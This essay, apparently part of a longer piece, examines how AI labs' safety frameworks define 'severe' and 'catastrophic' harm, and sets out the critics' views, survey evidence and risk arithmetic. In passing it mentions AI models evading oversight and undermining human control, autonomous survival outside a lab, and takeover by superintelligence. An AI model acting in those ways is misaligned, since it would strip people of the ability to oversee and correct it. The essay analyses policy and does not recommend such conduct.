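Two years and three revisions later, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now covers misaligned AI. Version 3.1, from April 2026, is the first with a glossary. The glossary has entries for Google's thresholds, assessments and safeguards but none for "severe harm", and it contains no figure for harm.

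The omission matters more since version 3.1 added a lower tier, "Tracked Capability Levels", for models that could cause "significant but not severe" harm. If a model could help someone carry out a chemical attack that kills 200 people, the framework doesn't settle whether that harm would be significant or severe. The answer matters because Google must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, for a model at a Critical level, but carries out a less demanding assessment for one at a Tracked level.

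Loss of control appears in both tiers. Google applies the lower tier when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It expects misalignment to become severe at higher levels of ability, which it defines by how much a model accelerates or automates AI research. A model at the highest level could replace any team of Google researchers working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. Google thinks the result "could be catastrophic" if threat actors gained such systems and nobody could defend against them.

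### The definition in the AGI safety paper

Google DeepMind has come closer to a definition in a research paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define a severe harm as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They deliberately describe a spectrum rather than set an exact threshold.

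Harms that happen regularly are never severe in their sense. Their example is a fatal crash of a self-driving car, because human drivers also cause fatal crashes all the time. They call existential risks that "permanently destroy humanity" clear examples of severe harm, citing Ord. They write that deciding the cases in between "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind" but for society, guided by its collective tolerance for risk and its idea of what harm is.

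The spectrum makes more sense given the category's purpose, which is to identify harms that must be prevented in advance. Shah and colleagues think developers of most technologies should release a product in stages, observe what goes wrong and fix it, but some harms are too great to learn from in this way. During the Manhattan Project, for example, scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation before testing one. Whether a harm counts as severe therefore depends less on the number of victims than on whether it would be too damaging to let it happen and then respond. Bostrom and Cirkovic reasoned the same way about existential catastrophes, but Shah and colleagues apply this reasoning to lesser disasters as well.

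Google leaves the borderline cases to society, but in the meantime its own governance bodies must decide whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, and to do that they need some idea of what counts as severe. Society has already given one answer through California's SB 53, which uses a figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Google published version 3.1 more than six months after SB 53 became law, but did not adopt that figure or the paper's definition, although it refers readers to the paper for details of safeguards.

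The advantage of not using a number is that severe harm does not have to involve casualties. If humanity permanently lost control of its future but everyone survived, the event could still "significantly harm humanity", whereas OpenAI's figures might exclude it. The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check whether Google applies the term consistently. With OpenAI's definition, they can at least argue about whether an event would kill thousands.

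The paper does not address every harm that fits its definition, or every route to existential risk, its clearest example of severe harm. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment, and they count an unintended loss of control as misalignment. They exclude "structural risks", where harm results from the interactions of many people, organizations and AI systems and no single one is at fault. These probably include the gradual handover of decisions to AI. They also leave the new risks of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to future work.

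### What the leaders say

In a February 2015 blog post, before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity. He signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, and less than seven months later OpenAI published the framework that included existential risk in its definition of catastrophic risk.

In Altman's latest essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, start from the belief that AI should empower people and leave them in charge. They see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Less than two weeks earlier, Altman had told the New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. According to EconoTimes' *Altman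 Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he said he and Brockman agreed that handing over control would be a "terrible idea", though they differed on the risks and safeguards.

The essay proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and a requirement that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want AI labs to agree on the limits. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the essay, calls the proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". This criticism is too harsh on the safeguards requirement, which resembles what OpenAI already does under its framework. It is fairer to say this of the limits, because evolving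 limits don't commit anyone to a particular ceiling.

Even so, the idea of a limit on intelligence goes further than OpenAI's policy. In version 2 of the policy, the company wrote that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability", and that safeguards can take many forms. Altman and Brockman now think that capability itself needs limits. They describe a danger of people losing control of the future, which also fits poorly within OpenAI's definition of severe harm because it could happen without anyone dying.

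In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results on reasoning models convinced him and a colleague that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime. They spent the night wondering how to alert people to what this meant.

At Google DeepMind, Hassabis and Legg signed the extinction statement in May 2023. Within a year they were among seven people who led the work on the first Frontier Safety Framework, which addressed "severe" risks without defining them, did not mention extinction, and left misaligned AI for later. Legg then co-authored the AGI safety paper, which names existential risk as a clear case of severe harm.

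## Explanations for the wording, and what critics say

Anthropic gave no reason for the word "catastrophic" when it rewrote its policy in 2026, and OpenAI gave none in the framework that replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm". Both companies have explained how they choose which dangers to test for, but most explanations of the wording are inferences by people who helped design the policies or by critics.

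### Thresholds that someone can test

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea behind safety frameworks in 2023. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He calls the frameworks "if-then commitments". If a model gains a certain ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model.

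*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes criteria for choosing which abilities to use as tripwires. Each should be an ability that might emerge fairly soon, is connected to a plausible threat, and calls for safeguards that are hard to put in place. The threat should have a "substantial likelihood" of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a "nontrivial likelihood" of causing more than $100 billion. The description of the ability should also tell people how to test for it, for example by checking whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task that is as difficult as making a biological weapon.

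Karnofsky mostly considered abilities that some humans already have, to avoid "entirely speculative scenarios". He brought up extinction when discussing AI that automates AI research, where he called the risks "speculative and highly debatable" but the stakes high. A year earlier, in *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) had put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if people developed sufficiently advanced AI soon and on roughly the current path, but he did not base the thresholds on that estimate.

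Anthropic and OpenAI have also said that they choose which dangers to cover partly by whether they can test for them. But the need for tests explains their thresholds better than their use of the word "catastrophic". A company can test whether a model helps amateurs make pathogens and still name human extinction as one reason for the test. OpenAI's first framework, for example, combined testable categories with a definition of catastrophic risk that included existential risk.

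### A word that covers more

Labs may use "catastrophic" because it also covers disasters that humanity would survive. Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI gave this explanation some support when he said the company's preparedness team worked on "merely catastrophic" risks as well as existential ones.

A threshold based on a smaller disaster can also give early warning of a larger one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped refine the idea of responsible scaling policies, made this point about Anthropic's first policy. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he put the probability that its ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". ARC Evals, a testing organization now called METR, advised companies on such policies. Its *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices* described the aim as reducing "risks of major catastrophes"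 without placing undue burdens on developers or preventing development when it is safe.

Another possible reason is that governments use the word "catastrophic", though the timing makes it less likely that the labs' wording came from there. Anthropic and OpenAI were both writing about "catastrophic risk" in 2023, two years before California defined it in SB 53. OpenAI dropped the term from its main definition five months before the state enacted the law, and Anthropic declines in its current footnote to adopt any statutory definition.

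Officials may be more receptive to "catastrophic" than to "existential". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) reports that a UK House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from more immediate issues. But the committee thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. A company that wanted those legislators to listen would have had good reason to write "catastrophic".

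### A word that is easier to believe

Karnofsky supported scaling policies partly as a compromise. He wrote that some people consider the risks he worries about "far off, farfetched or ridiculous", while others expect researchers to solve the problems in time or care more about staying ahead of rival countries. He thought all of them could accept a pause under specified conditions. His later primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), also argues that people can adopt such a commitment without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent. He was defending the conditional form of the policies, but the reasoning applies to their wording too, since a reader can accept "catastrophic risk" without accepting that AI might kill everyone.

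*Testing framings of EA and longtermism* (2024) reports pilot studies in which Rethink Priorities, a research organization, tested whether people respond differently to several terms. In one study, about 2,100 American adults rated how much they liked various fields and movements. The researchers randomly showed them names alone, descriptions alone, or both. "Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" had the same description, which mentioned pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology.

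When people rated names without descriptions, "global catastrophic risk reduction" was fairly popular, just behind "effective giving". They rated a related term, "existential security", relatively poorly. Adding descriptions raised the ratings of nearly all the names, apparently because many people had stayed neutral about names they did not understand. A safety framework comes with many pages of description, so its label may matter less to people who read it than to those who see only a headline.

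Another of the studies compared two descriptions of work on AI risk, one about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, and the other about threats that could cause "the extinction of humanity". Across eight causes, people generally liked the more controversial descriptions less, but they liked pandemic preparedness equally well when the description mentioned the possible destruction of humanity. The descriptions also differed in other ways, so the study cannot isolate the effect of mentioning extinction.

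Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages about AI would make people likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four messages, drawn from 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last of six themes, while weapons of mass destruction, which are much closer to the labs' thresholds, did moderately well. The experiment compared different topics, not different words for the same risk, and people can believe a message without signing a petition because of it. Still, the result gives advocates a practical reason to talk about these weapons before extinction.

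The same research is relevant to the suggestion that labs avoid "existential" because it is associated with longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. In Rethink Priorities' study of about 1,200 British adults, longtermism scored 4.75 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.95 for global catastrophic risk reduction and 6.00 for AI safety. A company would therefore gain little by advertising a link to longtermism. But the survey cannot show whether longtermism's lower score influenced any lab's wording, and the labs' leaders did sign a statement about extinction.

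### Customers and investors

Critics also suspect a commercial motive. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants to sound like a normal business to investors. Customers might well also prefer a software supplier that manages "severe harm" to one that discusses the end of humanity. Anthropic's stock market filing counts against this theory because it explicitly mentions existential risk. But this evidence is limited, since the law requires Anthropic to disclose risks to investors, while the company can choose the wording of its safety policy.

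Other critics make the opposite accusation, that talk of extinction serves the industry by making its products seem immensely powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions this causal claim and offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased investment in AI, which sped up development and in turn increased worry about existential risk. If alarming language attracts some investors and repels others, a company's commercial motive alone is not enough to predict which word it will choose.

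### Critics who fear extinction

Critics who take extinction seriously object mainly that the policies can make an intolerable risk sound manageable. Siméon Campos, who works on AI standards and risk management, objected to the name "responsible scaling" itself. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), he wrote that "catastrophic scaling" might be more apt if developers could not rule out a 1% risk of extinction. He had asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers for the annual chance that an ASL-3 system would cause extinction, and several gave figures above 1%, up to 5%. This informal poll of people he knew shows that some informed people were very worried, but it does not establish the size of the risk.

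Campos's more lasting objection was that the policies defined dangerous abilities without defining an acceptable level of risk. Anthropic had called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the outside world. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. He wanted criteria that pair a likelihood with a severity, such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humans.

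Christiano accepted part of this criticism. He thought very good scaling policies might cut the risk tenfold, but agreed that critics could fairly object to the word "responsible" if companies still exposed everyone to a 1% chance of extinction. He was open to another name and cared more about whether developers set out concrete conditions for stopping.

Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger agreed in a comment on Campos's post that the policies of the time were insufficient, but thought the important question was how they would affect later regulation. He expected that putting them into law would make stricter rules easier to pass, because AI's growing economic impact would keep creating opportunities to legislate. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger called good scaling policies "basically necessary as a first step" and complained that advocates of a pause had no coherent policy.

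Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signs as Gabe accused many supporters of scaling policies of lying. In a 2023 post, they argued that these supporters privately believed all progress toward human-level AI should stop, and that hiding this belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying. One commenter replied that it is not dishonest to campaign for a second-best policy because it is more likely to pass, as long as campaigners don't misrepresent what they would prefer. The commenter's example was someone who wants a $20 minimum wage but campaigns for $15.

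Another commenter thought the criticism applied to Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate on 16 May 2023. A senator asked about Altman's earlier description of superhuman AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and Altman answered by talking about jobs. When pressed, he said his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world". The commenter called this a lie of omission. Altman's answer was much vaguer than his 2015 blog post, but the charge of concealment is harder to sustain over a longer period, because he signed the public statement on extinction two weeks after the hearing.

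Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks mild language fails even as a tactic. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he discusses SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. He thinks politicians saw the bill as an attempt to entrench big companies in a normal industry, because a law that mostly requires annual reports looks "fishy" if its supporters believe everyone might die.

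A friend of Soares who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares conceded that the veto was consistent with both views. His newer evidence was the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Five of the seven national security professionals they approached for endorsements praised it strongly, but most of the AI professionals and elected officials they asked declined to comment. SB 53, which uses the milder term and relies heavily on reporting, became law. This somewhat supports the friend's view, though nobody can know whether a blunter bill would also have become law.

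Soares is trying to get people to act on AI risk, as are Trippenbach and colleagues, but they give nearly opposite advice. This may be partly because they studied different audiences. A security official who reads a whole book has time to follow an argument about superintelligence, while a survey respondent sees one sentence next to three others.

### One bar for very different disasters

Campos's demand for a likelihood as well as a severity is easier to assess with numbers. Expected deaths are an event's probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A 1% chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people amounts to 50 expected deaths. A 1% chance of an event that kills all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million, or 1.6 million times as many.

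To hold the expected deaths from extinction to the same 50, a company that tolerates the first risk would have to keep the probability of extinction below about 1 in 160 million. This calculation counts only people alive today, and anyone who gives weight to future generations would want an even lower limit.

A low bar for severity has the advantage that a company will have safeguards in place earlier, if models become able to help kill 5,000 people before they become able to help kill everyone. But safeguards that are good enough for the smaller danger may be far too weak for the larger one. Reducing the chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people to 1 in 10,000 would be a considerable achievement, but a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would still mean 800,000 expected deaths.

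The labs deal with this partly by using tiers. OpenAI, for example, requires stronger precautions at its "Critical" level, which it associates with millions of deaths from biological weapons. But the tiers are based on what a model can do, and do not specify how much smaller the remaining probability must be at the higher level. Karnofsky's damage criterion goes a little further, since he accepts a lower likelihood when the damage is ten times greater, but he expresses the likelihoods in words, not numbers.

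Probably no one could verify odds of 1 in 160 million for a technology this new. Even Campos's sample criterion, a 0.1% chance of killing 1% of humanity, allows about 80,000 expected deaths. Karnofsky expects that judgment calls will always be needed, because estimates of such threats will never be as rigorous as people would like. Campos replies that the nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1970s and learned to estimate rare accidents by practicing. US regulators now require reactor designs to have a theoretical core damage rate of no more than once in 10,000 years. A rough numerical limit would at least let outsiders dispute the number, which they can't do with "unlikely".

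### Critics who put present harms first

Some critics find even "catastrophic" too speculative. When OpenAI published its first framework, the AI newsletter *The Batch* called it a step forward but complained that its categories focused on "long-term, low-likelihood outcomes". The article, *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, urged OpenAI to add social bias and factual accuracy, which were already problems in its models. It also wrongly credited the company with leaving out AI's "likely mythical" existential risk, which OpenAI's definition of catastrophic risk explicitly included.

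The newsletter's description of the outcomes as long-term now looks wrong, because less than three years later OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The complaint about bias and accuracy does not depend on timing, but a company can have other safety policies alongside a framework for extreme dangers. *The Batch* itself noted that another OpenAI team worked on privacy and false information.

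A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a broader version of the complaint. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes the editorial's call to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics with this view often add that attention is limited, so worry about extinction crowds out worry about discrimination, misinformation or job losses.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short introductions, about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style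 of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much impact they would have.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The main sign of a reduction was in the second experiment, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for testing many hypotheses, and there was no such effect in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group of that experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

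These results count against the idea that extinction stories make ordinary readers stop caring about present harms. Such stories could still affect institutions, because legislatures have limited time and labs have limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction between readers and institutions, and notes that the effects on political agendas, funding and regulatory attention remain an open question. Hoes and Gilardi also measured reactions to only a handful of headlines, while the critics worry about years of coverage.

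### Whether the boundary should be there at all

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini object to defining the whole field of AI safety by catastrophe. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), they argue that research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms of any size caused by AI systems. On this view, work on bias, misinformation and privacy is continuous with work on the dangers that safety researchers have traditionally focused on.

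Their argument is about which concept of AI safety is best. A company could accept it and still keep a separate policy for the worst harms, because some safeguards are so expensive, or delay useful products for so long, that only a very large danger justifies them. But the company would then have no reason to equate "safety" with preventing catastrophes, or to regard harms below the threshold as someone else's concern.

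Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher of AI, questions whether the small harms and the existential ones are separate. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an "accumulative" one, where smaller social and ethical harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. Ord, by contrast, treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event.

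For example, misinformation might weaken trust in elections while automated hacking weakens infrastructure. A shock that a healthier society would have survived could then cause a permanent collapse, even if none of the earlier harms had caused thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Lowering a threshold for single incidents would catch some of these harms sooner, but nobody could tell from one incident, or from tests of one model, how close society was to collapse.
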